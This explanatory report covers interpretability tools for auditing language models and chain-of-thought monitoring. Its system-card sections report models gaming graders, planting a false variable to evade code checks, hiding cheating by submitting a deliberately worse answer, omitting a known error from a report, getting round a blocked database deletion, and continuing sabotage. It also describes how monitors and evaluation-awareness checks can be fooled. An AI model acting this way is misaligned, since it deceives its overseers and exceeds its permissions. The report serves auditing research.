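A model that recognises an audit may never mention it, so auditors want to read concepts that a model represents but doesn't express. One method for this is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It lists the words that an internal activation disposes the model to say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests it mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

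### From an activation to a list of words

The logit lens, one of the tools in AuditBench, also turns activations into words, but it skips the model's remaining layers. It works badly on activations from early layers, because the later layers would still have changed them a great deal. The Jacobian lens estimates the effect of those later layers.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one entry of the residual stream at one position and records how every entry of the final vector changes, at that position and at all later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these effects for every entry. If the residual stream is 8,000 numbers wide, the table has 64 million entries. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such tables over the positions in a thousand text samples, each 128 tokens long, to get one table for each layer L:

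J(L) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(L, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(L, t) is the residual stream at layer L and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. For Sonnet 4.5, they took the second-to-last layer as the final one, because including the last sometimes added noise. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the table and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(L) × h))

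The function norm rescales the vector, W is the table the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities form the list.

Averaging over prompts separates a concept from how the model is using it. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score of "8" by 2 on a prompt about a spider's legs but not on nine other prompts, and raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 on all ten. The first prompt alone would suggest that the direction means "8". Over all ten, the average increase is 0.2 for "8" and 0.5 for "spider", so the lens reads the direction as "spider". Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory that inspired the method, call the averaging its "conceptual heart" in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

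Another older method, the tuned lens, also has a table for each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's output, so it skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments before them. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the steps before the answer.

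The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the activations that are sums of a small number of these directions with positive weights. They usually set the limit at 25 or fewer, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". The result resembles a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that each entry is already tied to a token, so researchers don't have to infer a label.

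### Swapping spider for ant

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To find out whether Claude uses it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations:

h′ = h + (s − a) × (ant − spider)

Here s and a are the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the original activation, and the words in the last bracket stand for the directions of those two concepts. If s is 3 and a is 0.5, the researchers add 2.5 of "ant" and subtract 2.5 of "spider". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same. After they did this at every position, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

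The swap also works on plans. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the lens showed the rhyme word "fight". Replacing it with "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

On 50 questions with one unspoken step, swapping the intermediate concept for another produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answers themselves, which suggests that Claude uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for a concept such as "spider" contains a little of the answer "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly.

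A concept may also have a representation that the lens doesn't show. The researchers looked for one by averaging activations, without using the lens, over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each average into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed so that the concept couldn't re-enter it.

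Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This is good evidence that several computations use the same representation. But the summary leaves out how often such swaps failed. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%) with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the strength was doubled. At normal strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly before the swap. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

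### What Claude can do without it

At any layer, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, and Anthropic refers to "a few dozen concepts" in its summary. Dehaene and Naccache suspected this figure was too high, since several tokens can describe the same thing. Later tests with word lists supported them. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six showed up at a time across all the relevant layers, and one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of animals, the lens also showed animals that hadn't yet appeared in the list, as if the many tokens stood for a single category.

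The most informative experiment used passages in Spanish. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a question about the passage. Claude then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

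The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, including those in which the swap had no effect, so a word in the readout does not prove that the model is using it for the task. The lens can also miss information the model is using. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the length or for something worked out from it, such as the first letter of the number.

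To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at every position, varying the range of layers. They spared the tokens Claude was likely to say next, so that the removal wouldn't just prevent it from stating its answer. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Anthropic describes this as "deleting the J-space entirely", but adds that the researchers removed its most active contents.

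Anthropic's summary also lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the results are less clear. Removing the J-space had little effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, Sonnet without its J-space scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5, as it did on translation, summarising and writing sonnets. Removal hurt performance on school maths problems much less when Claude wrote out its working, probably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

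The researchers also tested whether changing what Claude would say when interrupted changes what it does when nobody interrupts, as it should if Claude reasons with representations of things it might say. They interrupted unfinished tasks with a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on replies that applied principles such as honesty. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and asked for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody had asked it to reflect. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, on deceptive instructions, removing the directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement.

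### What the lens misses

The lens can only show concepts that are a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so the lens shows "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations just before a passage would naturally continue with that word. The extension worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But researchers have to choose the words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

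Even a complete vocabulary wouldn't show how the concepts fit together. A list containing "assistant", "user" and "lie" could mean that the assistant intends to lie to the user or that it suspects the user of lying. Some lists make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may be too far from the output for an averaged table to work. In one experiment, the researchers fed Claude blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through, it jumped to one country or the other. They measured this without the lens, so something in the model does change where the lists become readable. The earlier layers may still contain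 words in a form that the lens can't read.

Nobody knows what determines which concepts enter the J-space, or how to predict whether a given task will need it. This may be the most serious gap for safety. Claude has had so much practice breaking lines that it does so without any visible count, and training could make a harmful habit just as automatic. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. The lens did show "reward" and "bias" in the model with a planted objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, while the logit lens showed neither. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for.

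The words the lens produces can also be hard to interpret. When researchers told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens's output. "Damn" appeared in 82% of these trials, compared with 30% for the version of the model before it was trained as an assistant. "Damn" never appeared when they told either version to think about the concept. Anthropic's summary says Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". The paper more cautiously notes that the word might be a response to the instruction rather than to a failure to follow it.

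### A replication and outside comments

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their contributions as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In his commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. This makes it unlikely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude or Anthropic's tools. Nanda found the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, and was persuaded that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens.

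He had expected something like this to exist. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down has to keep the 7 somewhere in the residual stream. Many later parts of the model may use the same concept, so it is efficient for them all to read it from one direction. He sees no such reason for concepts to match the vocabulary one to one, and thinks they are highly unlikely to. He is also not convinced of all the details of the J-space's structure, some of which may not hold in other models.

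Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful in audits, mainly as a source of hypotheses, and would like to try it on Gemini. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and he expects many false positives, some from the method and some from people misreading it. His explanation of how models recall facts suggests one way false positives could arise. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves both basketball and Chicago before it is clear whether either will be needed. If the lens shows them, an auditor could mistake something the model only looked up for part of its reasoning. Nanda adds that almost no existing interpretability technique would meet a stricter standard.

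His replication also produced the new finding that, on ambiguous sentences, Qwen's J-space contained Chinese characters for "what does this mean". These seemed to affect how the model processed the sentence. He calls this evidence preliminary.

Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, though they have a stake in their own theory and discussed the experiments with Anthropic while the paper was still changing. Their most useful contribution was to propose further tests from psychology. Anthropic then ran one in which Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say France by mistake when asked for a country the sentence was not describing. Removing "France" from the later layers made Claude less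 likely to say it in either case. The same word can therefore help to suppress an answer at one depth and produce it at another, and a reader can't tell from the list which it is doing.

### Decoders that write sentences

Other tools describe activations in sentences. Activation oracles, which AuditBench also tested, answer questions about activations. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train the two together, and the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must have carried. Both methods can express relations that a list of words can't. Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods also require far more resources and carry a greater risk of confabulation, or descriptions with no basis in the activation.

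Such decoders can invent things because they are language models themselves. Given an activation with traces of "webs", "animal" and "legs", an oracle could infer "spider" even if the model under study never had. The Jacobian lens can't make this inference because it only multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix. The two parts of a natural-language autoencoder can also develop a private code. For example, if the first model writes "the user is a sailor" whenever an activation has some unrelated property, the second can learn to restore that property when it sees "sailor". The reconstruction then improves even though the description is false.

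Gurnee and colleagues also built an "oracle lens", which describes an activation in short phrases. Unlike their extension for common words, it doesn't need a predefined list. Like a natural-language autoencoder, it has one part that writes a description and another that rebuilds the activation from it, but they trained the rebuilding part first and then froze it. On a prompt in which a user reports taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol, the lens's output included "dosage be toxic" before Claude had replied. Because the frozen part can't adapt to invented descriptions, they suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less than a natural-language autoencoder. But it also leaves out much more, since its phrases explained on average only 31% of the variance in the activations, after a rescaling.

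In another comparison of the decoders, an automated investigator used each one to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. The investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a natural-language autoencoder on four transcripts, and much worse on the other two. But the correct answers came from an earlier study that had used natural-language autoencoders. If an autoencoder description behind one of those answers was made up, the investigator lost points with the Jacobian lens for failing to find something the model had not represented.

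One disputed claim shows how hard this is to settle. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and Claude answered in Russian. According to the earlier study, Claude represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions. The lens may have missed this representation, or the autoencoder's output may have been false.

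A first check would be to run the autoencoder on similar English messages that Claude answered in English. If the descriptions mentioned a Russian user just as often, they would not be evidence about this conversation. Agreement with another decoder would be useful only if the two were unlikely to make the same mistake. Two language models trained on similar text might both label someone as Russian based on the same faint hints.

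The strongest check is the one the researchers used for the spider. They could change "Russian" to "English" in the description, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference between them to Claude's activations before "vodka". If Claude then replied in English, and equally large changes to unrelated details had no such effect, the description would very probably be right. If Claude still replied in Russian, the description might be invented, or it might be true but describe something that plays no part in the choice of language, as with "Spanish" when Claude continued the passage.

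## What internal analysis added to Claude's pre-release audits

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests the model and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Most of the tests examine behaviour, but the cards also include analyses of the model's activations. Many of these analyses concern evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them.

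### Blackmail in an unconvincing story

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model handles a company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair, which gives the model a motive and material for blackmail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 counts this test among the company's "more unrealistic evaluations".

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, behaved well in this scenario until researchers removed representations such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on treating the story as made up. If so, the behavioural test alone was a poor guide to what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a situation it treated as real.

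Anthropic had also compared sparse autoencoder features at different points in Sonnet 4.5's training to see which became more active on the same prompts. Anthropic later said this revealed "a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness" on alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and sabotage. If a model gets better at recognising tests during training meant to improve its behaviour, either change could explain better scores. The finding did not prevent the release, and Anthropic published it in the card that accompanied Sonnet 4.5.

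The same comparison on Opus 4.6 turned up nothing particularly concerning. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on prompts like the blackmail one, which may mean the model associated those prompts less with fiction.

### Subtracting a direction for being tested

For Opus 4.6, the researchers tried to suppress evaluation awareness directly. They recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. In the simplest pair, one prompt described an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with a user, and the other an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers then pushed the activations the opposite way at every layer while the model worked:

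h′(L) = h(L) − 0.1 × v(L)

Here h(L) is the activation at layer L and v(L) is the direction for that layer. They scaled the directions so that a strength of 1 matches the length of an average activation in the middle of the model. A strength of 0.1 therefore shifts a typical activation there by about a tenth of its length.

Unlike ablation, this subtracts the same amount whether or not the model represents the conversation as a test. If an activation contains 0.04 of the direction on this scale, ablation would reduce that to 0, but the subtraction takes it to −0.06. A negative value may amount to a firm belief that the conversation is real, or to something the model never encountered in training.

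The direction may also represent more than one concept. The prompts in the simplest pair differ in "simulated" as well as "testing", and if the model uses superposition, unrelated features may overlap with the direction. To see how much steering disturbs a model regardless of the concept, the researchers made control directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

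Anthropic tested each direction in its automated behavioural audit, in which AI models play the users, invent tool results and score Claude's behaviour. Suppressing the direction from the simplest pair made Opus 4.6 less likely to mention that it was being tested and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Anthropic gives the exact scores only in charts, but reports that Opus 4.6 under suppression misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 normally did, and less than Sonnet 4.5 normally did. Suppressing the other three directions for evaluation awareness had much smaller effects, as did the controls. The difference among the four directions is a reason for caution, because they should have had similar effects if they all captured the same recognition of being tested.

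Most of the increase came from cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might help with misuse more often in deployment than its tests suggested. But it also offered a more innocent explanation, that considering whether a request is a test is "simply a part of the model's strategy for recognizing misuse attempts". A crudely worded request for help with a crime looks suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. If the model uses the same representation in both cases, suppressing it removes a defence the model would have in deployment. Anthropic could test this by checking whether the representation is active on harmful requests from real users.

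When researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested, the model cooperated with misuse more often. Ordinary tests had not revealed this, though they had shown that the model sometimes mentioned being tested. The result didn't delay the model's release under Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of safeguards the company had also applied to earlier models. Anthropic said that none of the increases in misbehaviour it had observed "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment".

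### Good behaviour that suppression did not change

In tests, Opus 4.6 almost never resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, even under suppression. This looks much better than the result for Sonnet 4.5, but it is convincing only if the suppression worked.

The researchers checked this on the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle. They had the oracle interpret the activations at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether any interpretation mentioned being in a test. Without suppression, a very high share of responses had at least one such interpretation. Suppression nearly eliminated explicit mentions of testing and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, though the rate of unspoken awareness "remained fairly high".

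So Opus 4.6 may have refrained from blackmail while still representing the scenario as a test, and the experiment doesn't show what it would have done without that representation. The oracle may also have overestimated the remaining awareness, because a response counted as aware if even one of 50 interpretations was positive. If an oracle wrongly mentioned testing on 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64% of responses from a model with no such awareness.

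The same doubt applies to a check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Researchers suppressed evaluation awareness, and separately refusal, while Opus 4.6 answered practical biology questions. Its accuracy didn't change significantly, which is consistent with it trying its best. However, it could have kept holding back if it still recognised the test. Anthropic calls the investigation preliminary.

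### When suppression damages the answers

The researchers repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 before its release in May 2026, using 200 audit scenarios in which the model was somewhat more likely than usual to mention a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes three directions: the simplest one from the earlier experiment, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when unobserved.

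This time, suppressing each of the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, important omissions, and reasoning that didn't match the answer. In the scenarios with the biggest changes, Opus 4.8 often noted a relevant concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Behaviour that was already very rare, such as seeking power, stayed rare. Anthropic tentatively suggested that evaluation awareness makes the model a little more honest and thorough.

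But the suppression also damaged the model's output. A strength of 0.1 had caused very few strange responses in Opus 4.6, but in Opus 4.8 it noticeably reduced quality with every direction, especially the one for monitoring. One control direction did so much damage that the researchers left it out of their comparison of output quality. Anthropic acknowledges that the damage "confounds the interpretation of our results to some degree".

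The control directions also made the model misbehave more and mention tests less, though usually by a smaller amount. One of them reduced mentions of tests about as much as the real directions did. A direction unrelated to testing can't specifically suppress a model's recognition of tests, so some of the reduction probably came from the disturbance to the model. That disturbance might also cause a model to raise a concern in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer, which is the pattern the researchers found.

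The real directions still increased misbehaviour more than the controls did, so evaluation awareness probably had some effect of its own. The researchers could estimate the size of that effect by adjusting the strength of each control until it damaged the output as much as the real direction did, and then comparing how much misbehaviour each produced.

### Telling an audit from real work

The researchers also used the three directions as detectors, without changing anything in the model. They measured how strongly each direction appeared in audit transcripts and in real sessions in which Anthropic's employees had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The most realistic audits, which the company had based on real sessions, were the hardest to distinguish from real sessions, but only about 30% of them scored at or below the median real session. About 50% would have done so if the detectors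 could not distinguish the two. The analysis covered only audits with simulated tools, although Anthropic also runs many with real tools.

Researchers can ask a model directly to find out whether it can recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic reproduction, and asked which was real. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reprints the institute's results, along with those of a separate test in which the model had to continue a transcript that showed it already sabotaging safety research.

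| Model | Correctly identified the real transcript | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

The ability to recognise real transcripts doesn't alone explain how likely a model was to continue the sabotage. Opus 5 was best at recognising them and least likely to continue, as one would expect if it behaves well because it recognises tests. But Mythos 5 was second best at recognising them and by far the most likely to continue.

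In the institute's tests without a sabotaged transcript, Opus 5 said it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. It may have noticed more often without saying so. The institute cited evidence that models can act to some extent on awareness they don't state, and said it therefore "cannot be confident" that good results represent behaviour in ordinary use. In Anthropic's own audit, Opus 5 also mentioned being tested less often than other recent models did, and Anthropic said it was unclear why.

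### Unspoken reasoning about graders

Models also learn to recognise graders. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The grader, which may be a program or another AI model, can make mistakes, so a model could learn to work out what the grader will accept instead of what the user needs.

akulakov, in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, describes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The model used macros in a script despite a restriction on them. It then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, although nothing else in the script used that variable. A decoder translated the activations at that point into phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The written reasoning contained nothing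 like this. Anyone who read the script could have found the false variable, so the activations added a probable motive to misbehaviour that was already visible.

At other times, Mythos Preview wrote its motive down, so Anthropic could discover it without examining the model's activations. To check for sandbagging, Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and people reviewed the 20 it flagged. In one, the task was to train a prediction model. Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers and the scoring code, which let it produce predictions with almost no error. It wrote that such a result "would look suspicious if anyone checks" and submitted a less accurate version. Anthropic found this concerning, but didn't consider it a central example of sandbagging because the model was hiding its cheating rather than its ability.

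For Opus 4.8, Anthropic tried to measure how often such reasoning goes unwritten. It sampled tens of thousands of attempts from across the model's reinforcement learning and recorded activations at 50 random tokens in each. A natural-language autoencoder turned each activation into a short description, and a Claude-based classifier checked whether the description concerned a grader. In about 5% of the attempts, the classifier found unwritten reasoning about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In about 0.5%, including some where the prompt did mention grading, the model seemed to be adapting its work to exploit the grader.

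Anthropic says it is "not yet robustly confident in the pipeline". The true rate could be higher, because the researchers sampled only a small fraction of the tokens. It could also be lower, because of false alarms. If one description was enough to count an attempt, and the decoder and classifier together made one independent false alarm per 1,000 tokens, false alarms alone would produce a rate of about 5%. Anthropic said that earlier experiments gave it some confidence that the awareness wasn't simply an artifact of the decoder. The figures are also averages over training, so the finished model may differ.

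People reviewing the training had already seen Opus 4.8 write about graders. The new finding was that the model might also reason about them in ways a reader of its text wouldn't notice. Anthropic concluded that reading a model's chain of thought may not be enough to monitor this reasoning, but released the model because the effects on behaviour seemed modest.

Opus 5's card describes a case in which the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and mention the overlap. The decoder's descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although neither the task nor the model had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

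An accountant could have caught the error from the receipts. The decoder adds an explanation for the missing note. Anthropic doesn't report testing that explanation by editing the decoder's description, changing the activations to match, and checking whether the note returns.

### Knowing that an answer is false

Activations can also help distinguish a mistake from a falsehood that the model recognises. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image but hadn't attached one. The model made up a description. Its reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a sparse autoencoder feature for missing attachments was active during the reasoning. In other cases, a feature labelled "not legitimate" became active as the model gave up a correct claim after a user objected.

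Anthropic calls this "knowing dishonesty", but adds that it wasn't necessarily strategic. Even "knowing" may be an overstatement, because the parts of the model that produced the answer may not have used the information. The researchers also started from transcripts that other monitors had flagged, so behavioural evidence had already drawn attention to most of these cases.

Opus 5's card describes a riskier example. The model tried to delete rows from a database in active use, and a policy blocked the command. It considered asking the user to run the deletion but used a workaround instead. Just before it acted, the decoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as having approved the action, although the user had not. If the descriptions are right, the model was mistaken about its permission, and fixing that mistake is different from fixing a model that knowingly ignores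 its user. Training could teach it to look for the approval in the conversation before acting. But natural-language autoencoders can invent details, and this readout came from an early version of Opus 5.

Anthropic also used activations to search for problems while training Opus 4.8. The researchers chose concepts in advance, including deception, cheating and distress, and found autoencoder features for them. *White-Box Interpretability* gives examples of features Anthropic had used on Mythos Preview, such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

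The threshold guarantees many false alarms. If 50 such features varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The system is mainly useful, then, for deciding which transcripts to read. Among other problems, it found the model designing a solution around a narrow test instead of the requested behaviour, and switching repeatedly between two answers, which researchers had already seen in earlier models.

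This monitoring affected the finished model, because Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed. The company never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations, but as Amodei had warned, even indirect use leaks some information into training. If developers keep removing the situations that trigger a feature, the model may eventually misbehave in ways that the feature doesn't detect. Anthropic could check for this by reserving some features for the final audit.

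### Criticism of the Opus 4.8 card

In June 2026, a critic of the Opus 4.8 card questioned its construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. The critic argued that some of Anthropic's conclusions were more confident than its methods justified, but praised the company's openness and didn't claim that the model was unsafe.

The critic argued that the suppression experiment undermines the behavioural scores either way. If evaluation awareness makes Opus 4.8 more honest, some of its honesty depends on being tested. If something else caused the changes, the intervention doesn't measure what researchers designed it to measure. This is a persuasive criticism of the experiment. But in the second case, the experiment has failed to check the behavioural scores, which is not evidence that they are too high. The critic also left out Anthropic's more innocent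 explanation for Opus 4.6, in which the same suspicion would protect real users.

The critic made a similar argument about graders. Anthropic's review of training had found written speculation about satisfying a grader, in ways that departed from the task, in around 0.1% of attempts. The critic thought the best comparison was with the 0.5% in which the decoder found signs of exploitation. That suggests that most of this reasoning is not written down, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 0.5% includes attempts where the prompt mentioned grading. Anthropic thinks many of those may be fairly harmless.

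A third objection was that models from the same family had done much of the judging. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts, and a version of it also helped run the audit. The internal analyses have the same weakness, because Claude-based classifiers and investigators interpreted the decoders' output. Anthropic does test its judges for favouritism. For Mythos Preview, it labelled transcripts as coming from Claude or from another company's model and compared each judge's scores. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points out of 10. As the critic pointed out, such a test can detect bias caused by the label but not errors that the judge and the judged model share.

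The evidence also conflicted on how often Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that it did so more often than other recent Claude models, but results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### What raised the risk rating

None of this made Anthropic raise its overall rating of the misalignment risk from Opus 4.8, which thezvi quotes from the card as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". In July, Anthropic also rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low", despite the decoded reasoning about graders and the invented approval. It based this on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it had already rated, and on finding no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5.

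Anthropic raised the rating soon afterwards for a different reason. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for details. In September, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said auditing was "starting to get really hard".

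## Reading the written reasoning of OpenAI's models

Anthropic's audits of Claude relied partly on decoding activations. OpenAI has relied more on reading what a model writes before it answers, which is a simpler method. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes monitoring this chain of thought as the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training carries over to new situations. OpenAI research scientist Bowen Baker called the method "pretty wildly successful" at catching misbehaviour, according to Futurism, citing MIT Technology Review. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that the method worked less well on its newest model.

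### Text that feeds back into the model

A model produces its chain of thought one token at a time, just as it produces its answer, so reading it does not directly show the model's internal computation. The text and the computation can differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum described carrying the 1, although the model had done the sum partly by estimating. In another example, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers asked the model which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

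Developers still treat the text as evidence because long reasoning may have to pass through it. Within a standard transformer, information moves only upward through the layers. Attention lets a position use results from earlier positions, but only from lower layers. The one route from the top back to the bottom is to write a token, which the model then reads as input. If a model has L layers and writes n tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is therefore

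(n + 1) × L

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a layer can do one step. A model with 80 layers needs 13 passes, so it must write at least 12 tokens before it answers.

This argument doesn't apply to tasks that take few steps, such as remembering a nickname. It also shows only that the model must write something, not that a person could understand it. In principle, a model could hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which researchers call steganography.

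### Hints that models used and did not mention

Anthropic ran a well-known test of faithfulness in 2025. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39%.

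Those models are now old, but the design exposes a lasting weakness. Adopting a suggested answer takes very few steps, so the model can do it without writing about it. A model planning a long piece of sabotage would be more likely to need to write out its reasoning. For this reason, researchers now often measure monitorability, which is whether a reader can work out a particular fact about what the model did from its chain of thought. The text can be monitorable in this sense even if it leaves out most of the computation, as long as it reveals that fact.

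### A fragile opportunity

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group, which included Pachocki, Baker and Neel Nanda, called monitoring models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They acknowledged that it would miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does.

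Monitoring a model's written reasoning is fragile partly because training can easily make that reasoning less reliable. If developers penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to stop writing this and keep cheating. OpenAI therefore tries to reward results without grading the reasoning behind them. Pachocki says the company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. However, OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear harm to monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

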